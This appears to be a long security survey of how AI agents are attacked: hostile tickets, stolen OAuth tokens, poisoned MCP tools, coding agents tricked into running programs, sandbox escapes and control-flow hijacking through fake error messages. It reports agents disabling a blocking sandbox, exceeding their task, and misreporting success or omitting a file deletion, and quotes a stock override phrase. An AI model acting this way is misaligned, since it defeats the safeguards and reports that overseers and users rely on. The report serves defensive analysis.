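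ServiceNow has since reduced what an agent inherits. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a list of approved roles for each agent. The agent then runs with

roles in use = (roles of the person who started it) ∩ (roles approved for the agent),

where ∩ means the roles that appear in both sets. An administrator may have roles for personnel files, finance and the help desk, but an agent approved only for the help desk gets only that one. Victor Chen, who works for ServiceNow, dates this feature to the December 2025 release and says that customers have to configure it. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains how an administrator with sufficient rights can override the requirement by ticking "allow all roles".

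Role masking would help most against the worst of Costello's results, because an agent without the administrator role should not be able to make someone else an administrator. Role masking would probably not have stopped the copying, because the stronger agent's approved roles would have to let it read and update tickets, which is its ordinary work.

ServiceNow's automatic limits would not have caught the copying either. One aborts new runs after five matching updates to a record within 15 minutes. Another detects runaway agents, but it counts an episode only if at least 25 records are involved, and by default it only issues a warning. These limits are meant for agents stuck in a loop, and Costello's attack needed just one update to one ticket.

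### The Drift theft: connections without a chatbot

Costello had to get a model to misuse its access, but in August 2025 a group of thieves stole the access itself from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Salesloft owns Drift, a chat assistant that businesses put on their websites. According to The Record, these businesses usually connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of their dealings with the people who use the chat. For many of them, one of those systems was Salesforce, a widely used database of clients, sales and support cases.

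The connection relied on an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one application access to her account with another service without handing over her password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator connects Drift by opening its settings, clicking a button to connect Salesforce, logging in to Salesforce and authorising the connection. Salesforce then issues a token, which Drift stores and sends with every later request. Access tokens often expire quickly, so the service may also issue a refresh token that the application can use to get new ones without asking the administrator again.

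Anyone who has a token of this kind can normally use it. The administrator may have logged in with a password and a code from her phone, but Salesforce checks these when she authorises the connection, and neither Drift nor a thief with the token needs them afterwards. A company like Salesloft keeps the tokens of all its customers, so one break-in can give access to accounts at hundreds of businesses.

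Salesloft and Mandiant, the Google-owned firm it hired to investigate, have published the sequence of events. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked for secrets. They then entered Drift's computing environment at AWS and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. Mandiant later reported that the attackers also stole secrets from environment variables, settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. That could explain how they reached AWS, but Mandiant does not make that connection in its summary.

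The attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce directly. They did not deceive a language model by sending Drift's chatbot a hostile message or hiding an instruction in a page or record, so even a perfectly trained model with a perfect guardrail would not have stopped them. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the theft to a "third-party AI agent". That correctly describes the product that held the tokens, but readers could take it to mean that the agent did something wrong.

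### What the thieves took, and from how many

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's threat-intelligence group, describes the theft. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They counted the records of each type, then downloaded users' contact details and up to 10,000 support cases in a single query.

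Google believes the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People sometimes paste credentials into support requests, so a database of old requests can contain logins for other systems. The attackers deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and its customers could use them to see which queries had run.

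Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft said at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections still missing.

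Google's report does not give the number of affected organisations, but the group told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The larger figure may include businesses that lost nothing, while the smaller one leaves out those that had not disclosed an impact or finished checking. The losses also varied. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found one exposed email account and no intrusion into its Salesforce data.

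The email thefts show how a narrow token limits what attackers can reach. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers could read only the email accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other mailboxes in the same company. If the lamp shop's chat product only needs to look up a customer's name and latest order, its token should not allow it to export the shop's entire complaint history.

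Customers could also have limited which internet addresses could use a token. Salesloft states that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known list of addresses, while the attackers' requests came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have refused those requests. However, the attackers had been inside Drift's own environment and might have been able to get around this restriction by sending requests from there.

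### Instructions in a tool's description

Drift's customers knew whom they had trusted with their data, but connectors built on the Model Context Protocol may come from developers their users don't know. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes thousands of servers written by volunteers and the public registries where users find them.

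Such a server can attack an agent through tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions in a tool's description. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, point out that the model reads these descriptions before it does anything. Suppose the lamp shop installs a free tool that checks delivery addresses. Its description could contain an instruction to include the customer's recent orders in every address check, and the orders agent would then send them to the tool's owner in what looks like an ordinary call. The hidden instructions can also be to misuse a different tool, so the poisoned one need not run.

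The owner can also change a description after the shop has approved it, which security specialists call a rug pull. Alfred and Bob's scan checks for this by storing a fingerprint of each approved tool and raising an alarm if the fingerprint changes. They acknowledge that the scan would accept a tool that was already poisoned when it was approved.

That gap seems to matter, judging by a 2026 survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Ox Security, a software security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including MCP servers, agent skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) and ordinary code packages. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 per cent ran code as soon as they were installed or imported. According to Ox, 82 per cent were malicious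 in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

The 22 per cent is a share of the flagged servers, not of all MCP servers. The magazine does not give the number of flagged servers, so readers cannot work out the overall rate from its report. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, for example, the 22 per cent would be about one in 450 of all the servers it examined. Ox also did the count itself, and it benefits when companies worry about these components.

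It is still good evidence that attackers are interested in agents, because somebody had to write those instructions and publish them. Among the agent skills that Ox flagged, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44 per cent told the agent to send data out, and none ran code on installation. The attackers relied on text that an agent would read and obey. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives a smaller but more reliable count. It scanned a public directory of skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, including some that installed malware or stole data. Neither count shows how many companies used the components or lost anything through them.

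An attacker may be able to buy a defunct server's address instead of publishing a new server. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covers an earlier Ox survey, which found that over 2 per cent of 5,095 server addresses no longer led anywhere, and that some were for sale. Whoever buys one can impersonate the original server, and any agent still set up to use that address would connect to the buyer's server.

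The same article describes a test of human approval. A malicious server requested a harmless file from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file containing secrets and received it without the user being prompted again. Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented. Ox used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer one might have refused, but the permission would still have allowed the request, so the user was relying on the model alone.

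### The five questions for both cases

The answers for ServiceNow describe Costello's test, before role masking became a required setting.

| Question | ServiceNow's weaker agent | ServiceNow's stronger agent | Drift's stored tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | The administrator's, and that of anyone who can file a ticket | The weaker agent's request, and the records it opens | Nobody's has to, since a thief uses the tokens directly |
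| What can it decide? | How to sort a ticket, and whether to ask for help | Which records to read and what to write in them | Nothing; whoever holds a token chooses the queries |
| Which rights does it hold? | The administrator's, limited by its tools | The administrator's, with tools to read and change records | Access to the data each customer had connected |
| What is the worst result? | It recruits a stronger agent for the attacker | It gives an ordinary user a confidential record | Thieves copy customer data from many companies and find further passwords in it |
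| What stops it? | A team without stronger agents, or a narrow fixed identity | Approval of each change, or a narrow fixed identity | Narrow tokens, limits on where they work, and revocation |

Revoking the tokens cut the thieves off from Salesforce but did not recover the data they had copied. ServiceNow's customers cannot stop a hostile ticket by revoking access in the same way, because the ticket exploits the rights of an administrator who needs them for her work. Customers can delete the ticket once they find it, but until then any agent that opens it may follow the instruction again.

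## Command-line access: coding agents that run an attacker's program

Costello's hostile tickets could only make ServiceNow's agents do what their tools allowed, such as reading and updating records. A coding agent, which writes and tests software for a programmer, usually has a much broader tool called a shell, a program that runs typed commands. An attacker can reach the agent without going through a router by putting text in the files that the programmer asks it to work on.

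### One permission for the whole machine

The lamp shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount, so the harness can reject any amount above the purchase price. A shell takes a line of text that can start any program on the machine. That program can read and change files, install software and open network connections with the rights of the account that started it. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* points out that these rights normally cover the owner's cloud credentials and the SSH keys that log her in to other computers. The agent can therefore use any credential the account can read, even if nobody meant to give it that credential.

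Developers accept this because one shell replaces dozens of separate tools, as NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains. It is also hard to allow only harmless commands, because a coding agent has to run a project's tests and install packages, and both can execute code that a stranger wrote. Even without a shell, an agent that can write files anywhere may be able to change a startup file that another program later executes.

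### A security review that ran the harmful program

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published on 8 July 2026, describes how Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf got two widely used coding agents to run a hostile program during a security check. The institute studies AI policy. Its researchers tested standard installations on Linux, with no added plugins or connectors:

| Agent | Versions tested | Models | Mode |
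|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| OpenAI's Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

In both modes, a classifier decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. At the time, users had to turn these modes on.

The researchers added a harmful program to a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up map coordinates. They also added files that made running it look like a normal part of checking the project. They then asked each agent, in one sentence, to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the project's documentation, inspected the added files, judged the program safe and ran it without asking for approval.

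Suppose the lamp shop's programmer wants to use such a library to estimate delivery times and, as a precaution, has her agent check it first. The check starts the attacker's program on her laptop, even if she has not installed the library.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it. Both models still ran the program. A better model may detect more problems without being safer, unless it also stops when it finds one.

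The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate. The test ended once the program ran, so the researchers stole nothing and did not try to gain further privileges. They acknowledge that Claude Code had stopped a cruder injection, in which the maintainer of another project told agents to delete that project's tests and code. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) found no reports of criminals using the new attack.

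The work fell outside both companies' rules for reporting security flaws, but the institute told them about it and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment by the time *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* was published.

The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot remove the flaw, and that no agent able to execute code should read untrusted data. It also questions whether AI helps defenders at all. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI accepts the institute's account of the flaw but rejects its doubt about AI's value to defenders. He blames a setup that combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier for protection. His narrower conclusion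 fits the evidence better. The demonstration shows that a review can endanger the machine it runs on, but the institute did not compare that danger with the number of flaws such reviews find.

### A classifier in place of human approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans what the agent reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The second examines shell commands and other risky actions before they run. This check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tools' results, so hostile text in a file cannot influence it directly.

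A gap in this design may explain AI Now's result. If the agent writes a program and runs it, the code is in the agent's tool calls, and the classifier can evaluate it. The harmful program in the geopy folder came with the project, so its contents could have appeared only in tool results. The classifier would have received a request for security testing and a matching command to run a security check. Auto mode's default rules include one against running code from outside repositories, and it is unclear why that rule did not stop the program.

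Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent of the actions through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher rate, largely because the classifier does not check edits to files inside the project.

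Five weeks after AI Now's report, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that people are worse than auto mode's classifier at stopping dangerous commands. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

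The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the lamp shop's programmer, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. The commands were also openly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence of how either would do against a disguised program. Human approval may still work where requests are rare and important. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

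Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review. Auto mode made little difference to the Claude models, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks on them succeeded with approvals switched off. Auto-review made more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03 per cent of attacks on it succeeded without auto-review.

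Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have put Claude at a disadvantage. But a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks does not guarantee resistance to others. Sonnet 5 had run AI Now's program in a slightly older version of Claude Code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes another successful attack on auto mode. That attack began with a request to summarise a web page.

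### Filters that check the text of a command

Some agents use a simpler check that compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. This is weak because the shell rewrites the text before running it, for example by removing quotation marks and filling in variables, so a command that matches nothing on the list can still become a forbidden one.

Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source agents and found that ten left the shell open to attack. Five of the ten had a filter that failed in this way, three had no such filter and relied on a person's approval, and two used a sandbox. Users can turn off both the approval step and the sandbox. The attacks worked only if the model followed the hostile text and no person had to approve the command.

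Adversa AI sells security services, but this survey is better evidence than the firm's claim about GPT-5's router. For the survey, the firm recorded the version of each agent it tested, ran the agents' own filter code and checked whether its commands had taken effect.

The eleventh agent, Continue, splits a command into parts as the shell would before comparing it with the list, and asks the user when the result is unclear. In its default mode, it blocked each of the 24 attack commands or asked the user about it. In its command-line version with automatic approval, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run.

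### From one command to a breach

A harmful program does more damage if it can reach other systems. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own and other AI systems to find weaknesses, assessed several agents over six months and repeatedly found the same four failures. NVIDIA does not report how many agents had each failure. It also offers a sandbox product, but its recommendations do not depend on that product.

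| Failure | What the attacker gains | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No access control on the agent | Anyone on the company's network can give orders to an agent that holds another person's credentials | Accept only named users, and give the agent no more rights than the user has |
| Arbitrary code execution | The attacker chooses which program runs | Remove the shell if possible, or allow only a few commands in an isolated environment |
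| No limits on outgoing traffic | The program can send out data or let the attacker type commands from outside | Block all outgoing connections except to a short list of necessary addresses |
| Secrets in plain text | The program finds keys to other systems | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue tokens that expire quickly and have few rights |

In the geopy case, the first control would have made no difference, because the person who asked for the review was entitled to use the agent, but the other three would have helped. Suppose the lamp shop's programmer keeps the payment provider's main key in a settings file on her laptop. The harmful program reads the file and sends the key to the attacker, who can now pay out any sum from his own computer. The limits on the orders agent's refund tool do not apply to him. If the laptop blocks connections to his server, the program cannot send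 the key there. If the file contains only a token that expired an hour ago, the attacker can do little with it.

Limits on outgoing traffic slowed NVIDIA's testers because they had to do everything through the agent's chat, but they still persuaded several agents to reveal secrets in their answers. An attacker who hides his program in a library cannot read that chat, so blocking the network should hinder him more. But the list of permitted addresses has to be strict. Anthropic reports that, with no attacker involved, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a network rule that permitted that site for ordinary work would have let it through.

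NVIDIA's testers often got past both instructions to avoid dangerous actions and second models that judged each action. In some cases they only had to claim to be administrators or to be debugging the system. The company therefore recommends controls that the agent cannot change and that do not depend on a model's judgement.

### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

Even a sandbox may fail to contain a bad command. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel describe seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for computers that run agents.

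Most of the attacks exploited the agent's permission to write in the project folder, which it needs to do its job. Programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some execute what they find. For example, the agent writes a settings file, and the code editor later runs the command in it with the programmer's full rights. Vercel's relay provided a different way to escape the sandbox, because it accepted forged tool calls from inside.

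| Product | What got past the sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An altered copy of Python, which the editor's Python extension ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected place, which led the Git extension to run a program | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A project file with commands that ran automatically | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command approved by name, despite harmful options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
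| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service, which did work the agent could not do itself | Fixed, according to Pillar |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS missing from a list of blocked ones | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | A task written into the project's settings, which the editor later ran | Google lowered the severity |

OpenAI paid a reward for the Codex finding. Google, which makes Antigravity and Gemini CLI, considered the two Antigravity attacks hard to carry out because a developer first has to trust a hostile project. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google's objection is weakened because reviewing strangers' projects is one of the jobs that companies advertise for coding agents.

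A similar disagreement continued into the autumn over the browsers built into five coding products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers Forever Security's work on them. In VS Code, Codex and Claude Desktop, a hostile project file, once opened, could read other files across the disk, including SSH keys. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the firm's reports because the user had already agreed to trust the project folder, though Anthropic accepted another company's report filed a day later. OpenAI had not replied. On 29 October, VS Code and Codex still had no fix.

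Gal Weizman of Forever Security objects that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone clicks the button. The high approval rate in Anthropic's figures makes this plausible. AI Now's attack did not depend on that button, because its instructions were in an ordinary documentation file rather than in the settings that trigger the warning.

A restriction that an agent can switch off gives little more protection than a written instruction to the agent. In an attack on Cursor, a web page contained a hidden command for the agent, which the user had to approve with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

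Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions from the project each time they start, so text planted there can also affect later sessions. Like ChatGPT's false memory, it keeps working after the original source is gone. AI Now's attack also worked when the researchers put their text in this file. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes a persistent injection of this kind in Codex, presented in August. OpenAI tightened its own procedures for code repositories and now warns developers to treat the file as untrusted.

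### The five questions for a coding agent

The answers for the agent without a sandbox refer to AI Now's test, and those for the sandboxed agent refer to Pillar's findings from before the fixes.

| Question | Agent without a sandbox | Agent in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text gets in? | The programmer's, and that of anyone who wrote a file in the project | The same |
| What can it decide? | Which commands to run, in any order | Which commands to run inside the sandbox, and what to write in the project folder |
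| Which rights does it hold? | Those of the account it runs under, including stored credentials | Those the sandbox allows, plus whatever outside programs do with its files |
| What is the worst result? | The attacker's program controls the account and steals keys to other systems | The same, if an outside program executes a file the agent wrote |
| What stops it? | A separate machine without secrets, and a block on outgoing traffic | Outside programs that do not execute the agent's files without approval, and the same block |

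The lamp shop's programmer would be safest reviewing the library on a disposable machine that has no keys and no internet access beyond the connection to the model. The hostile program may still run there, but there is little for it to steal and few ways to send anything out. She also has to be careful with the review, since the agent wrote it after reading the attacker's files. The AI Now Institute advises against passing such output automatically to other software. If the review goes straight to a second agent with access to the shop's servers, that agent may receive the attacker's text too.

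## From a web page to the command line: an experiment on three multi-agent frameworks

AI Now's coding agents read the attacker's files and also ran his program. In a multi-agent system, one agent usually opens web pages, another runs programs, and a supervisor passes work between them. An attacker who can only write a web page then has no direct contact with the agent that runs programs. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech showed that he could still reach it, because the system's own agents would pass his program along.

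They call the attack control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a program's parts run, here the order in which the agents act. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the success rates they measured are out of date. The mechanism depends less on the model, because it exploits how agents report to each other.

### An error message that the attacker wrote

The attack exploits the difference between data and metadata in the agents' reports. Suppose an employee of the lamp shop asks a multi-agent assistant to summarise a forum page about dimmer switches. The forum posts are data. A report that the page did not load is metadata, and the supervisor responds to it by trying another agent or another method. This kind of error recovery is much of the reason for having a supervisor.

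Both kinds of information reach the supervisor as text, often in the same message, so an attacker can write a page that looks like an error. The web agent truthfully reports what it found, and the supervisor mistakes the attacker's text for the agent's own account of how the task is going. The researchers describe this as laundering the attacker's request through a trusted agent, which becomes a confused deputy.

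The researchers wrote three fake error messages. One imitated a Python error, one imitated a refusal from a WordPress website, and one was a general access-denied notice. In the simplest version, they claimed that the only way to see a file's contents was to run it as a program, and they named the agent that should do so. The file also contained the attacker's program.

### One run as a path through a graph

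Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a directed graph:

MAS = (A, C), where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} and C = {cᵢⱼ : 1 ≤ i, j ≤ n}.

The vertices A are the agents, and an edge cᵢⱼ carries the output of agent Aᵢ to agent Aⱼ. Each run produces an action trace, which lists the agents' actions in order and the output that led from each action to the next. The attack is an input d′, such as a web page. After an agent reads d′, every later action in the trace is one the attacker chose.

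The paper's appendix contains the log of such a run in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. The user asked the system to visit a web address and report what it found.

1. The web agent opened the page and returned its text, a false refusal that demanded a key.
2. The coding agent reported that it was blocked and wrote a short script to download the key.
3. The code-running agent ran the script and saved the key as a file.
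4. The file agent opened the file and returned a second false error, which said that the file had to be run as a program. The attacker's code followed.
5. The code-running agent replied that nobody had given it any code to run. This message was genuine.
6. The coding agent apologised and wrote a command to run the file.
7. The code-running agent executed the command.

The trace is therefore web → coding → running → file → running → coding → running. If the page had been harmless, the first step would have been enough to answer the user. Every later step served the attacker, but each message used a connection that the system needs for ordinary work, such as the one that passes code from the coding agent to the agent that runs it. A check on which agents may contact each other would have allowed every message. Similarly, ServiceNow's orchestrator was doing its normal job when it recruited a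 stronger agent for a hostile ticket.

The attacker's code was a reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. The researchers changed the code-running agent so that it recorded a marker instead of running this program. They also set up a server to detect any connection that got through.

### Success rates by framework and model

The researchers chose three open-source frameworks that needed little configuration. In AutoGen, they tested three ways of deciding which agent acts next. Magentic-One has a supervisor that keeps a ledger of the task, Selector has a supervisor without a ledger, and Round-Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. They also tested CrewAI's default supervisor and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter.

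They combined three false errors with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, so each percentage is normally based on 60 runs. With so few runs, a result of 58 per cent is plausibly consistent with a true rate between about 46 and 70 per cent. The table gives the results for the redirecting web page, which sends the system to download a second file, as in the run above.

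| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The averages printed in the paper do not match these rows. Magentic-One's four rates average 67 per cent, for example, but the paper gives 58. For AutoGen, the averages for the web page and for a hostile local file appear to be swapped. The paper's headline range of 45 to 64 per cent is therefore too low, as the rows give averages from just under 50 to 77 per cent.

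The Round-Robin results complicate the explanation. The order of turns is fixed, so no supervisor chooses which agent acts next, yet with three of the four models the attack succeeded at least as often as under Magentic-One. The coding agent gets its turn anyway and can see what the web agent reported, so the false error only has to change what the coding agent writes.

Success also depended on the form of the hostile input. With GPT-4o, the attack from a local file succeeded in 87 to 97 per cent of AutoGen runs but only 8 per cent of MetaGPT runs. In the AutoGen tests, a single web page containing both the false error and the program succeeded in 0 to 37 per cent of runs, always less often than the redirecting page. A screenshot of the redirecting page, with no extractable text, succeeded in up to 65 per cent of runs. A video of the researchers reading the attack aloud also worked occasionally.

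On CrewAI, the team also tested data theft. The hostile text contained instructions to compile a profile of the user, including her social security number, then download a script and use it to send the profile away. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded in 37 per cent of runs when the text was in a local file and 27 per cent when it was on a web page. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the web-page attack succeeded in 3 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that stronger supervisors are better at carrying out attacks with many steps.

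### What the comparison with ordinary injection proves

When a user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never opened one. The same model ran the attacker's program in 58 to 90 per cent of the web-page tests above. Its training against harmful requests gave the user little protection there, because no agent received a request that looked harmful. The two Gemini models never refused a direct request and carried it out in 37 and 41 per cent of cases.

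The researchers also tried three stock injection texts from earlier studies, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. These succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of runs. The researchers treat the gap as evidence that control-flow hijacking is a new kind of attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection.

The two categories overlap, because a false error telling an agent to run a file is also an instruction hidden in content and so fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. The attacks also differ in other ways. The stock example printed in the appendix is an open request for a reverse shell and leaves the system to write the code, while the false errors supplied finished code without saying what it did. Part of the gap in results may come from these differences rather than from the imitation of metadata. Refusals cannot explain all of it, because the Gemini models often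 carried out the same request when it came from the user.

Ordinary injection sometimes succeeds. In tests on legal work reported in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded in 9.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software and 66.2 per cent against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's. Those attacks tried to cause actions such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, which a model may be less likely to recognise as malicious than opening a reverse shell.

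### Systems that ran code after an agent had recognised the danger

In one CrewAI run, the code-running agent noted that executing the hostile file could be a security risk. It wrote and ran a harmless substitute, then said the original file probably contained a simple greeting. The system then noted that it had not retrieved what the user wanted, opened the hostile file again, and executed it.

One AutoGen run began with a file containing one of the stock injections. The coding agent refused, warned the user and recommended a malware scan. The code-running agent then sent its routine message that it had found no code to run. In response, the file agent wrote a reverse-shell command as an example, with a comment that nobody should execute it. According to the paper, the code-running agent executed it. The printed log has placeholders instead of the attacker's address, so it does not show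 that this run connected to anyone.

In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the supervisor. The supervisor then ordered it to run the code. An attack also compromised AutoGen once when the user had asked only about a harmless file. After answering, the agents opened the next file in the folder, which contained the attack.

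These failures were also hard to detect afterwards. The team asked GPT-4o-mini to identify successful attacks in the logs. It missed many, including the reverse shell in the seven-step run above, so the team used text searches and manual checks instead.

### Why safe parts did not make a safe whole

Each refusal applied only to the agent that made it, because the frameworks had no rule that extended it to the whole system. A supervisor's job after a failed step is to find another way to finish the task, and it treats a refusal like any other failed step.

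Even a high refusal rate is inadequate if the supervisor can keep trying. If an agent refuses a harmful command nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request is likely to refuse it again. But the supervisor may reword the request or give it to another agent, and either change can remove the reason for the refusal.

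The agents also lack context that would reveal the danger. In the seven-step run, the web agent saw a strange page but no program, and the code-running agent received a short command from another agent. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for a similar result. The researchers planted one hostile email in a real archive and asked an assistant ordinary questions about the mail. A single agent with GPT-4o ran the attacker's script, which stole login keys, in 2 to 4 per cent of runs, while Magentic-One with the same model ran it in 56 to 80 per cent. The researchers also adapted the attack's wording to the multi-agent system, so the number of agents may not fully explain the difference.

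Extra agents can also stop an attack, because any of them may fail to pass the hostile text on. In *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), one agent read a poisoned page and saved a summary, which a second agent used to send a report. Wang used a unique code in the hostile text to trace where it disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 left the text out of the summary in all 40 runs, so the second agent never received it. GPT-5-mini passed it on in 3 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek each passed it on in all 8 of their runs. The samples are small, and the attack text was undisguised. Hostile text disguised as an error message might get through more often, because a good summary would normally mention that a page had failed to load.

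A second agent gives little protection if it repeats the first agent's mistake. In one run logged in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for a summary of a page about Python programming. The agent that read the page obeyed a hidden instruction to delete a file. The supervisor had a second agent check the summary, but that agent opened the same page and obeyed the same instruction. The supervisor accepted both reports and did not mention the deletion in its answer to the user.

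### Similar tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Cornell Tech experiment with models from 2026. The closest test is in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026), which compared a single agent with a team of agents in CrewAI. Both versions had the same model, tools and task. The user asked for a purchase and told the system to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The checkout page returned an error, and a forum post by the attacker recommended uploading the shop's session data to a "validation" site. Session data keeps a customer logged in, so a thief can use it to take over her session.

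| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

Each percentage covers 36 runs, 12 with the standard instructions, 12 with added safety rules, and 12 in which the agents had to plan before acting. The agent that uploaded the file had saved the session data itself, but no longer had that context when another agent asked for the upload. Asking the system in advance to apply fixes from forums made the attack easier. The attack also resulted in data theft rather than code execution. Still, a false fix for an error worked on models released well after the Cornell Tech study.

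GPT-5.2 was the exception, but its result is not evidence of a safer design. Most unsuccessful attacks on the GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it had no access to a tool, a fault that would also interrupt legitimate work. Adding safety rules reduced the attack success rate to zero for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 team but barely changed it for the GPT-5.2 team.

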